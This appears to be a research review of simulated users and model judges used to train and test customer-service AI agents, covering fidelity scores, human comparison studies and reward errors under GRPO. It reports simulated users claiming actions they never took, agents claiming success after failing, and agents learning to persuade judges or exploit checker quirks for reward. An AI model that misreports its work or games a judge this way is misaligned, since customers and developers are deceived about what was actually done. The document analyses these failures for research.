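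More faithful users also had longer conversations. Across the seven users, the agent's average number of turns had a correlation of 0.955 with the user's fidelity and 0.594 with the agent's reward. Seven users are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but the first is strong enough to be hard to dismiss. Two users can therefore produce similar rewards in training while giving the agent quite different amounts of practice at finding things out. Zheng and colleagues also suspect that agents would learn to exploit a user's shortcuts.

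Simulated users sometimes report actions they haven't taken. In one telecom episode, the agent asked the customer to turn off airplane mode. Gemma-26B, playing the customer, replied "I'm turning off this Airplane Mode now" and then said it had waited a bit. It had not called the tool to do so, and the phone was still in airplane mode afterwards. The agent earned full reward anyway, so either a later action solved the problem or the final check didn't depend on airplane mode. In another episode, the same model said a picture message had gone through, although the last check on the phone had returned a failure.

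These false reports were discovered because the phone is executable and records which tools the user called. In a retail task, a customer might claim to have posted a parcel or found a receipt, and there would be no data to check the claim against.

Simulated users can score low on fidelity for different reasons. When Jain and Sandhu left out the disclosure criteria, Qwen3.6-35B rose from sixth place to third, while Gemma-26B fell from fourth to last. How well a simulated user withheld information was almost unrelated to how well it followed its other instructions. Qwen3.6-35B would therefore be a poor choice for an agent that needs practice at asking questions, but Gemma-26B would be worse than Qwen3.6-35B for an agent that needs accurate reports from the customer.

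### What a faithful user costs

A training run needs many conversations, so the price of the simulated user matters. Jain and Sandhu suggest setting a minimum fidelity and choosing the cheapest model that reaches it, which is Gemma-31B for a minimum of 0.84 and Gemini 3.5 Flash for 0.86. For 64 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, or 64,000 conversations, Gemma-31B would cost about $1,100 and Gemini 3.5 Flash about $3,600. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would cost nearly $12,000 and be less faithful than either.

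The rule is sensible, but the scores are too imprecise for such fine thresholds. Gemini 3.5 Flash leads Gemma-31B by 0.019, and with 375 episodes per user, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. In telecom, Gemma-31B was more faithful. Spending the extra 2,500 dollars may therefore not improve fidelity at all, though this is worth checking on the tasks in the training set.

### How far to trust the fidelity score

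Fidelity measures only whether the simulated user follows its instructions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* examines whether it also behaves like a real customer.

Even as a measure of how well simulated users follow their instructions, the score depends heavily on one model. Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote the criteria and graded the conversations, so if it misread a brief, it could repeat the mistake in its verdicts. One of the two researchers read ten tasks in full and checked another 50 criteria and verdicts, and they changed their procedure twice because of the results. No second person checked the same material.

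The telecom tasks allow a test without a model judge, because a correct solution includes actions that the user has to take on the phone. At least one of these actions was missing in 54 of 658 episodes, yet the grader marked the user as meeting every criterion in 23 of those 54. Some of these users probably did nothing wrong, since the agent may never have asked for the action, but the grader may also have missed some real failures. Counting the missing actions as violations would have changed each user's telecom fidelity by between 0.009 and 0.070 and left the ranking the same.

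Running each task only once is a more serious limit for comparisons between similar users. All seven models ran at a temperature of 1.0, so a user that gave away its phone number once might not do so the next time. The only agent was GPT-5.5, which is a strong one. A weaker agent might depend more on receiving everything in the first message, and premature disclosure would then raise its reward more than it raised GPT-5.5's.

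Jain and Sandhu did not train any agents, so they can't tell whether an agent that practises with talkative users later asks too few questions. They propose an experiment to compare agents trained with faithful users to agents trained with unfaithful ones.

Bao and colleagues trained agents with a user that has roughly the opposite problem. They replaced random sentences in the user's replies with a note that the sentence was inaudible, so the agent missed information that the simulated user treated as already given. On retail tasks where each sentence had a 40% chance of being replaced, their 4-billion-parameter agent trained with the normal user succeeded 41.2% of the time. An agent trained with missing sentences scored 39.2% under the same condition, so the training had not helped. On a set of booking tasks, a prompt that made the agent ask five times as often after a missing sentence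 hardly changed its success rate either. Training with missing sentences helped on the booking tasks only after they changed the algorithm to credit individual turns separately. A user that makes the agent ask for information may therefore be necessary for learning to ask good questions, but with plain GRPO it is probably not sufficient.

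## How simulated users compare with people

A simulated user can follow its brief exactly and still behave unlike a customer. Suppose the brief describes a woman who wants to return a lamp and knows her email address. A simulated user might open with "Hello! I'd like to return an item, please," give the address when asked, and thank the agent at the end. It would probably do well on Jain and Sandhu's fidelity test. A person with the same brief might write "lamp return", mistype her address, and answer a question about the order with "not sure". An agent trained only with users like the simulated one would get no practice at handling a mistyped address.

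People also depart from their briefs, for instance by forgetting half of what a brief says, so a simulator that copied people exactly would lose points for fidelity to the brief. To find out whether simulated users resemble people, researchers have to have people play the same role, and two studies have done this with τ-bench.

### The same tasks with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 adults in the United States play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks. Three different people did each task, for a total of 495 conversations. The researchers then ran 31 language models as simulated users on the same tasks. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

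The participants played a part described in a brief and had no real problem to solve. GPT-5 screened the conversations and removed those in which the participant had played the role or answered the survey carelessly. To test this screening, one of the researchers labelled 51 conversations by hand. Of the 36 that GPT-5 accepted, 34 were good, but it rejected 6 other good ones. The people in the comparison were therefore fairly conscientious, and real customers may be messier.

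The User-Sim Index is the average of six scores, each from 0 to 100. Four of them cover behaviour: communication style, how the user gives information, how it asks for clarification, and how it reacts to errors. Each of the four combines several measurements, such as the share of messages with a polite word. If M is the simulator's average on a measurement and H is the people's average, the score is:

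score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

A simulated user scores 100 if its average equals the people's average, and 67 if its average is twice as high. For example, GPT-4o used a word like "please" or "thanks" in 49.0% of its messages, while people did in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48.

The fifth score compares how often the agent succeeds. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty and computed a calibration error:

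error = Σ over groups b of (share of tasks in b) × |success rate with the simulator in b − success rate with people in b|

The score is 100 × (1 − error). The sixth score comes from a survey about the agent and measures how closely a model's ratings match people's.

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
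| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Task outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31 simulators. UserLM-8B is a small model trained specifically to play users. The people's scores come from comparing the three groups of participants with one another, so they show how high a perfect simulator could reasonably score.

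The index of 97.4 for people's ratings is surprisingly high, given that each rating is a personal opinion about a separate conversation. But even if people agreed with one another only as well as the models agreed with people, their index would be about 89, well above 76.0.

The index gives rare behaviours as much weight as common ones. On a subset of 50 tasks, people asked a clarifying question in only 0.8% of their messages and GPT-5-mini in 0.0%, so GPT-5-mini scores about 0 on a behaviour that is rare even among people. The behaviour scores also compare averages, so a simulator that is always equally polite could match people's average politeness without reproducing the variation among them.

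A high index doesn't guarantee realistic success rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an index of only 61.9, but its calibration error was 0.086, close to the 0.081 between groups of people. DeepSeek-V3.1's error was higher, at 0.119. Calibration error is the better measure for predicting how often an agent will succeed with people, while the behaviour scores are more useful for finding simulated users that give an agent realistic practice.

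### What people write and what simulators write

These are some of the measurements behind the scores:

| Behaviour | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | GPT-4o: 1.0% |
| Messages with a polite word | 15.3% | GPT-4o: 49.0% |
| Identifiers (such as order numbers) per message | 2.6 | UserLM-8B: 4.8 |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | GPT-4o: 14.6%; UserLM-8B: 3.0% |
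| Messages that express certainty | 1.0% | UserLM-8B: 10.6% |
| Messages that propose a different approach | 8.4% | GPT-4o: 19.1% |

Short messages can create extra work for the agent. In one retail task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name, a postal code and, if possible, an order number. The human participant replied "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent failed to identify the account and had to ask again. When it later asked which order the purifier was in, the participant was not sure. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and postal code in a full sentence and said it didn't remember the order number. The agent found the order immediately, and the conversation took three turns.

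People and simulators also react differently when something goes wrong. In an airline task, the agent looked up a reservation that didn't match the trip the customer had described. The human participant became curt and twice wrote that it was the wrong reservation. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right one, and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong reservation. Agreeing this readily could turn a small misunderstanding into a wrong change to the database.

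The figures on reactions to errors are less reliable than this example suggests. Zhou and colleagues counted words like "frustrated" and "instead" in all of a user's messages, without checking whether the agent had just made an error. The figures therefore measure how often users sound annoyed or change their approach, whatever the cause.

Simulated users also reveal too much too early outside customer service. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared them with real chatbot users in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*. Real users' first messages contained 56% of what they wanted on average, while those from two ordinary models playing users contained 70 to 77%.

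The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the τ-bench conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", in which customers are polite and provide complete information, so the agent avoids the hardest part of the job. This explanation is plausible, but people who misread the brief also lower the success rate, and such mistakes are partly a product of the experiment.

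### Models are generous about how a conversation felt

After each conversation, the participants answered a survey about the agent. Zhou and colleagues had language models answer the same questions. They looked most closely at GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was about average.

GPT-5.1 rated the quality of the interaction much higher than people did. On whether the agent felt human-like, with the possible answers "no", "partially" and "yes", GPT-5.1's average was 1.11 steps higher than people's, more than half of the scale. On a five-point question about whether they would use the agent again, its average was 0.83 points higher. But its average rating of whether the agent had completed the task was slightly lower than people's, by 0.15 points.

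The participants' chat window showed some of the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which a few participants found verbose. This may have made the agent seem more robotic and widened the gap between their ratings and those of the simulated users. Even so, there is little reason to expect a language model that only reads about a tedious conversation to rate it as someone who sat through it would.

### Why people disagree with the reward

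τ-bench gave the agent a reward of 0 in about 180 of the 495 conversations, but the participants judged 70.6% of these successful. They judged 33% of the conversations with a reward of 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful. Taken at face value, these figures mean the participants were no more likely to call a task successful when the reward was 1 than when it was 0.

Part of this disagreement may come from the wording of the survey. People could answer "no" and give as the reason a company policy that the agent had clearly explained. A correct refusal earns a reward of 1, even though the customer didn't get what they asked for. Of the conversations in which people chose this answer, 81% had a reward of 1.

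The participants could also see traces of tool calls but, unlike the code that computed the reward, couldn't open the database or compare it with the target. If an agent puts the refund for the lamp on the gift card and reports that everything is done, the customer has little reason to doubt it. Agents often report success after failing. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 1,730 failed episodes from τ²-bench. The agent's last message claimed a completed action in 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, but in only 3% of the telecom failures, where the customer's phone shows whether the repair has worked. Advani sorted the messages by their wording, so the count probably includes agents that did act but got a detail wrong.

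A third study suggests that people judge success poorly when they can't see its effects. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people independently rated 150 τ²-bench conversations. Of the conversations they rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so their satisfaction did not predict success. A language model did better when it could read the customer's goal and the tool calls and was told to check whether the agent had solved the problem. In a larger set of conversations, 40.2% had failed, but only 20.0% of those the model approved had. When a model rated only how the conversation felt, without seeing the goal or the tool calls, 32.7% of those it approved had failed.

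The reward sometimes fails an agent that handled the customer's request correctly. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer cancels two reservations and asks what their other flights cost in total. The agent made the right changes and correctly answered 708 dollars, but it failed because the reward code required the answer to contain "1628".

A participant may also have forgotten part of the brief. Suppose the brief includes a lamp return and a change of address, but the participant asks only for the return. The agent can do everything the participant asked and still earn a reward of 0, because the address doesn't match the target. Both the participant's verdict and the reward are reasonable, but the verdict is based on what the participant asked for and the reward on the full brief.

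For these reasons, the 70.6% is weak evidence that the state check evaluates the data incorrectly. The participants' ratings are better evidence that the reward doesn't measure service quality, because they rated efficiency, human-likeness and the other qualities almost the same whether the agent's reward was 0 or 1. Training an agent only on this reward therefore does little to make it pleasant or quick.

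### Customers in four countries

The second study, *Lost in Simulation* by Seshadri and colleagues, used GPT-4o as the agent and first tested how much the choice of model simulating the user matters. On τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Its success rates with GPT-4o and Kimi K2 Thinking as users were in between.

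They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To select tasks, they had GPT-4o play both the agent and the user five times on every retail task. They picked three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five, 18 in total. Each participant did four.

The agent succeeded in 45.2% of the conversations with people in the United States. On the hardest tasks, it never succeeded with the simulated user but succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On the moderately difficult tasks, its success rate was 60% with the simulated user and 39.0% with people.

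The results also differed between groups. This table covers participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in all four countries. The calibration error is calculated much as in the first study, here in percentage points:

| Group | Agent's success rate | Calibration error of the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
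| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| United States, African American English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The simulated user was the worst match for speakers of African American English and for participants in India. Over the 18 tasks, the agent's average success rate was 50% in simulation, not far above the 46.2% with Indian participants. But the simulated rate was often too high or too low at individual levels of difficulty, and those errors partly cancelled out, so the average isn't enough to judge a simulator.

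The gap between the two American groups was wider among older people. With participants aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time for speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% for speakers of African American English. The gap between the dialects remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The agent called the right tool with the wrong arguments in 39.0% of tasks for speakers of African American English, compared with 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English. Because all the recruited speakers of Standard American English were White and all those of African American English were Black, the study can't fully separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

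Small differences in the last column mean little because each group had about 40 people doing four tasks each, which leaves only about 27 conversations at each level of difficulty. With so few conversations, even a perfectly calibrated simulator would show an error of around 5 points by chance, so the 3-point gap between India and Kenya could easily be noise. In the full American sample, which was about three times as large, the errors were 11.7 for Standard American English and 20.3 for African American English, a gap that is much harder to explain by chance.

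### An easy mode with some hard tasks

The first study's "easy mode" finding describes the average, and the second study's average shows the same pattern. The agent's success rate in that study was 50% with simulated users, compared with 45.2% with people in the United States. The second study found errors in both directions because simulated users also made the agent look worse on the hardest tasks.

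Some of the error on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers chose them. They classed a task as hardest if the agent failed all five simulated attempts, but an agent with a true success rate of 20% would fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Some of these tasks were therefore probably easier than they looked, even with a simulated user. When Seshadri and colleagues repeated the simulation with a less polite user, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, although the average success rate fell only from 50.0% to 46.7%.

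There may also be a real difference, because a simulated user tends to handle the same brief in much the same way each time. If its approach misleads the agent, it may do so in every attempt. Different people approach a task differently, and some happen to phrase the request in a way that works. On easier tasks, this variety can only lower the success rate, because some people will make a mistake that the simulator never makes.

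Seshadri and colleagues have some evidence about those mistakes. They read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, matched for difficulty, and decided who had caused each failure:

| Cause of the failure | With people | With simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| User | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| Agent | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Both | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Other | 2.2% | 8.9% |

Users thus caused most failures with people at least partly, which affects how to interpret the lower success rates with people in both studies. Some of their mistakes, such as giving an ambiguous answer, are ones that real customers make, and an agent should learn to handle them. Others happened only because participants were playing a role. A participant can misread which lamp the brief wants returned, while a real customer usually knows which lamp is broken. In this respect, the difference between 63.6% and 77.8%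 probably overstates how much harder real customers are for an agent than simulated ones.

### Why stronger models aren't reliably better customers

Zhou and colleagues compared each model's index with its general ability, as measured by a popular chatbot ranking. Stronger GPT models tended to be more realistic users: GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 62.1 and GPT-5.1 scored 73.5. The other families showed no such trend. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2.

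This is probably because developers train these models to be assistants. A good assistant gives complete, well-organised answers and goes along with suggestions, and both habits make a simulated customer less realistic. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models stay in the user's role. The simulated user asked a quiz question, and the assistant said it didn't know the answer and asked the user for it. A real user who needed help wouldn't know either. GPT-4o-mini stayed in the user's role in 80% of these conversations, but the stronger GPT-4o did so in only 39% and otherwise tried to answer its own question. GPT-4o was also more likely than GPT-4o-mini to give up its original request when the assistant suggested talking about something else.

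A larger simulator isn't reliably better for training either. In a small experiment, Bao and colleagues trained agents with users simulated by a 20-billion-parameter or a 120-billion-parameter model. Early in training, each agent did better with the simulated user it had trained with, but later each did better with the other one.

Both human studies used models that are now old, and newer ones don't always err on the side of agreeing. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had clearly agreed or disagreed with something the user believed. Models then wrote the user's next message, and another model judged how often the user pushed back:

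| User | After the assistant disagreed | After the assistant agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Four of the five models pushed back more than people did. GPT-6 Luna was as likely to object when the assistant agreed with the user as when the assistant disagreed, because it mostly reacted to whether the assistant was right. In one conversation, a user claimed that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but GPT-6 Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

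These were general conversations, so the rates may differ in customer service. But a simulated customer with this habit might correct an agent that misstates the refund rules, whereas most real customers would believe it. The agent would then get help during training that it won't get from most real customers.

### Why specially trained simulators scored lower

Zhou and colleagues tested four models trained to write like users, and none came close to the best general models, although such models should do better if assistant training is the problem. CoSER-8B scored 67.2, UserLM-8B 62.0, HumanLike-7B 59.8 and HumanLM-opinion 46.9. The agent succeeded less often with all four than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble with complex briefs rather than to realistic difficulty. UserLM-8B sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service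 agent.

Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8B on about 344,000 real chatbot conversations. They gave it only a short summary of what each user wanted, without the details, so that it would learn to choose its own words. τ-bench gives its simulated users almost the opposite kind of brief, full of exact items and conditions that they have to get right.

Gul and colleagues measured this trade-off with tasks that had between one and seven parts. They checked how much of the task the simulated user conveyed, and whether at least one of three detectors took its messages for a person's:

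| Parts of the task | UserLM-8B: conveyed | UserLM-8B: passed as human | GPT-5.6 Luna: conveyed | GPT-5.6 Luna: passed as human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 76% | 97% | 22% |
| 3 | 65% | 59% | 88% | 3% |
| 5 | 57% | 39% | 83% | 1% |
| 7 | 47% | 29% | 78% | 1% |

GPT-5.6 Luna, an ordinary assistant model, conveyed most of even the longest tasks but rarely sounded human. UserLM-8B, a specialised user simulator, sounded more human but left out more than half of a seven-part task. τ-bench's detailed briefs favour assistant models, so the low scores of specialised simulators there don't show that special training is a bad idea.

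Training simulators on real customer conversations may make them more realistic. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) found that models of up to a billion parameters trained this way could seem realistic to human evaluators, while a prompted GPT-4o-mini scored very low. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf models distort how difficult an interaction is, and presents a purpose-built simulator as an alternative.

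### Customers who can change their minds

Participants in both human studies were given their goals, as the simulators were. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* instead compares simulated users with real customers. It uses 2,790 conversations between an automated sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom later paid.

In a study, Liang Chen gave a language model the beginning of a real conversation and had it write the customer's next message. A second model then classified both the real message and the simulated one. For customers who eventually paid, the real and simulated messages were very similar. For those who didn't, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones, and 21.9% of the real messages seemed to be weighing up the purchase, compared with 40.1% of the simulated ones. Where real customers wrote that they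 were busy and then stopped replying, the simulated ones asked about the price.

A customer who wants to return a lamp is less likely to lose interest than someone hearing a sales pitch, but she may well give up when the agent asks for her order number a third time. Training only with patient simulated customers gives an agent no incentive to avoid repeating the question.

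## How simulator errors become wrong rewards

Mistakes by simulated tools and customers do much of their harm by distorting the reward, so that a bad attempt looks good or a good one looks bad.

### Three wrong rewards for one lamp

Suppose the shop has one tool that marks an item as returned and another that pays the refund, and the agent calls only the first. In a real database, the lamp would be marked as returned and the customer would get no refund. But a simulator may respond that the return is complete and that 40 dollars are on their way to the card, because returns usually end that way. The agent tells the customer this. A model judge reading the conversation sees a tool response that confirms the refund and gives a reward of 1. Training on this reward then makes the agent more likely to skip the refund call.

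If a simulator invents a rule, correct actions can go unrewarded. Suppose an agent makes the correct tool calls to process a return, but the simulator rejects it because there is no receipt number, which the real shop doesn't require. If the agent apologises and the conversation ends, the reward is 0. If the agent instead asks for a receipt number, the simulated customer makes one up and the next call succeeds, the reward is 1. Training then encourages the agent to ask for receipt numbers unnecessarily.

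A simulated customer can cause a wrong reward even when the tools are real code. Suppose the agent misreads the rules and offers to refund half the price. The customer is instructed to ask for the full 40 dollars, but she accepts 20, thanks the agent and ends the conversation. A judge may take her satisfaction as a sign of success and reward the agent.

A state check on real data would correct all three rewards. "Real data" here means that the agent's calls run as code on the shop's database:

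| Mistake | Likely reward from a model judge | Result of a state check on real data |
|---|---|---|
| The tool reports a refund that nobody paid | 1 | 0, because the refund row is missing |
| The tool rejects a valid return | 0 | 1, because the code accepts the return |
| The customer accepts 20 dollars and leaves | 1 | 0, because the refund should be 40 dollars |

The same check would be much less useful on a simulator's own record. The return would be missing from that record too, so the check would repeat the mistake about the receipt. Liu and colleagues found that simulators often give the right response but record the wrong data, so the check would also mark some correct attempts as failures.

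Real data doesn't solve the problem of a simulated customer who leaves too early. A real customer would probably have objected to the 20 dollars, and the agent could then have corrected its mistake. With the simulated customer, the agent correctly gets a reward of 0 but no practice at recovering from the mistake.

### Right data, wrong behaviour

Even a state check on real data can reward unwanted behaviour, because an agent can produce the right data by the wrong procedure. For example, it might refund the lamp without checking whether the return period has ended.

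Advani cites a study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas in which between 27% and 78% of the successes reported on τ-bench involved a violation of the proper procedure. Training may favour such violations. When an agent handles refund requests, a careful attempt takes more steps and so has more chances to go wrong, while a careless one fails only if the customer should have been refused. If the training tasks contain few such customers, careless attempts can receive a higher average reward.

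Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested which kinds of check detect faults like this. He built a refund desk out of ordinary code and wrote a program that handles every request correctly. He then inserted one fault at a time into these correct runs, which produced 300 faulty runs alongside 100 correct ones. A 14-billion-parameter model judged them in two ways, either from only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, or from the full record with an instruction to check every step. These are the results for four kinds of fault:

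| Fault | State check detects it | Judge that sees only request and reply | Judge that checks every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund without the eligibility check | never | no more often than it flags the correct run | always |
| Refund of an unauthorised amount | always | no more often than it flags the correct run | always |
| Agent stops before acting | always | always, but it also flags 34% of the correct runs | 96% |
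| Invented promise in the final reply | never | 50%, but it also flags 34% of the correct runs | 18% |

The judge that checked every step caught the procedural faults that a state check misses, and it flagged none of the 100 correct runs. But neither judge reliably detected false promises to the customer. The choice of model also mattered, since an 8-billion-parameter judge with the same instructions flagged every correct run as faulty. The faults in Mohammadi's study are single changes to scripted runs, so an agent's own mistakes may be harder to detect.

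### The expected reward

A little arithmetic shows when wrong rewards are merely a nuisance and when they reverse what the agent learns. Let s be the agent's true success rate, a the false positive rate (the share of failed attempts that earn a reward) and b the false negative rate (the share of successful attempts that don't). A success earns the reward with probability 1 − b, and a failure earns it with probability a. The expected reward is therefore:

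s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a = a + (1 − a − b)s

Suppose simulator errors cause 20% of failures to be rewarded (a = 0.2) and 10% of successes to go unrewarded (b = 0.1). An agent that succeeds 60% of the time then earns 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.62 on average, and one that succeeds 80% of the time earns 0.76. The errors shrink the difference between them from 0.20 to 0.14, but the better agent still earns more. This holds for any two behaviours as long as a + b is below 1 and both rates are constant. If a + b equals 1, all behaviours earn the same, and if it is above 1, worse behaviour earns more.

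The order can also reverse when a + b is below 1 for ordinary attempts, if the false positive rate depends on what the agent does. Suppose another agent never returns the lamp but closes each conversation so convincingly that the judge accepts 90% of its attempts. Its average reward is 0.90, while the honest agent with a 60% success rate averages 0.62. An agent that succeeded every time would also average 0.90, because the judge wrongly rejects 10% of successful attempts.

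### What GRPO does with wrong rewards

Subtracting the group's average removes the constant a from GRPO's advantages, but the errors also change the standard deviation. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the resulting gap between the average advantage of a real success and that of a real failure:

gap = (1 − a − b) / √(q(1 − q)), where q = a + (1 − a − b)s

Here q is the expected reward, and the square root is the standard deviation of the rewards in a large group. If the agent returns the lamp correctly in a quarter of its attempts and every reward is correct, the gap is 2.31. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, it falls to 1.45. Random errors shrink the gap more when success is rare. For an agent that succeeds in only 2% of its attempts, the same errors reduce the gap from 7.14 to 1.71, because only about 8% of the attempts that earn a reward are then real successes.

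In this theory, as long as a + b is below 1, random errors slow the agent's learning, but it eventually becomes as good as it would have with perfect rewards. Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code and corrupting its rewards. As predicted, the model improved when a + b was below 1 and got worse when it was above 1.

But real training runs end after a limited time. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, lists the final scores from this experiment for a + b = 0.7. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) gives another reason for a lower final score. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, and a weakened reward signal is less able to outweigh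 that penalty.

Some models tolerate random reward errors well. In one mathematics experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, a model trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions scored 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. Another model collapsed when the rewards for 30% were reversed, so this tolerance can't be relied on.

Errors that the agent can cause are more dangerous. Consider a large group of attempts at the lamp return, half of them honest with a 60% success rate and half of the persuasive kind that always fails. The average reward is 0.76. These are the average advantages:

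| Kind of attempt | Average reward | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and successful | 0.90 | +0.33 |
| Honest but failed | 0.20 | −1.31 |
| All honest attempts | 0.62 | −0.33 |
| Persuasive, always failed | 0.90 | +0.33 |

GRPO encourages persuasion here as strongly as real success. Honest attempts receive less reward on average because some of them fail and the judge detects most of those failures. As training makes persuasion more common, the average reward rises from 0.76 towards 0.90, which looks like progress on the developer's graph, but the true success rate falls from 30% towards zero.

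An agent can learn to exploit an error in the reward only if it first happens to produce the behavior that the error rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The model trained with this checker had an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct one. When the trick worked only half the time, the model did not adopt it, which makes sense because it could get more reward by solving the problems. In another experiment, a model acting as judge tended to accept phrases that sound like the start of careful reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's answers became just "Thought Process:".

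### How often model judges accept failed work

The measured false positive rates of model judges vary widely. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, compared judges with people on tasks in which an agent uses websites. This table covers 106 trajectories labelled by outside annotators. WebVoyager and WebJudge are existing judges, and the Universal Verifier is the researchers' own:

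| Judge and the model behind it | False positive rate (a) | False negative rate (b) | 1 − a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.61 |

A newer model doesn't always make a judge more useful for training. With GPT-5.2, WebJudge accepted fewer failures but also rejected more successes, so its overall signal became slightly weaker. The rates of rejected successes are rough estimates, because only about 17 of the 106 attempts succeeded, judging by the published scores.

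The Universal Verifier writes a list of criteria for the task, then looks for the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. Its false positive rate was 0.01 on another 140 trajectories, but Rosset and colleagues had used those while developing it, so the rate of 0.08 is the better guide to how it would do on new tasks.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent figures by comparing Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts with those of the official checkers for three computer-use benchmarks. As a judge, the model accepted 15.4% of the failed attempts on Android phones, 27.9% on desktop computers and 24.8% in scientific software. The code that the model wrote to check each task was hardly better, accepting 16.9%, 25.9% and 21.7%, partly because it sometimes looked for the result in the wrong place. A check therefore isn't reliable just because it runs as code. The paper's own system,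 which explores the application before deciding what to check, accepted between 5.4% and 13.9% of failed attempts.

A judge's flagging rates on ordinary tasks can also overstate how much it helps GRPO. Mohammadi's judge that saw only the request and reply flagged 61% of the faulty runs and 33% of the correct ones, a difference of 28 points. Much of this difference arose because the judge flagged some kinds of request more often than others, whether or not the agent had made a mistake. When Mohammadi compared each faulty run with the correct run for the same request, the difference was only 16 points. The 16-point difference is the relevant one for GRPO, because GRPO compares attempts at a single task.

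False positive rates also seem to depend on the agent's behaviour, as in the example of the persuasive agent. Rosset and colleagues compared a small web agent, Fara-7B, with an agent based on GPT-5. On one benchmark, the built-in judge accepted 23% of Fara-7B's failures and 49% of the GPT-5 agent's. On another, the rates were 25% and 49%. The reference verdicts came from the Universal Verifier instead of people, so the exact rates are uncertain. But a higher rate for the stronger agent is plausible, because its failures probably look more like successes. If so, a judge that works well at the start of training may become less reliable as the agent improves.

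In customer service, confident language misleads judges. Advani gave five models conversations from τ²-bench and asked whether the agent had completed the task. In every failure in the main test, the agent claimed success. He measured how often a judge would rate a random failure as more suspicious than a random success. The best result was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing, and giving the judges the full task description didn't improve on it.

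Advani also found that the judges were far more likely to recognise a failed conversation as a failure when the agent admitted that it couldn't help than when it claimed to have finished. Training with such a judge would therefore teach an agent to claim success when it is about to fail. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and others of similar age or older, so current models may do better, but the pattern is the same as in the persuasion example.

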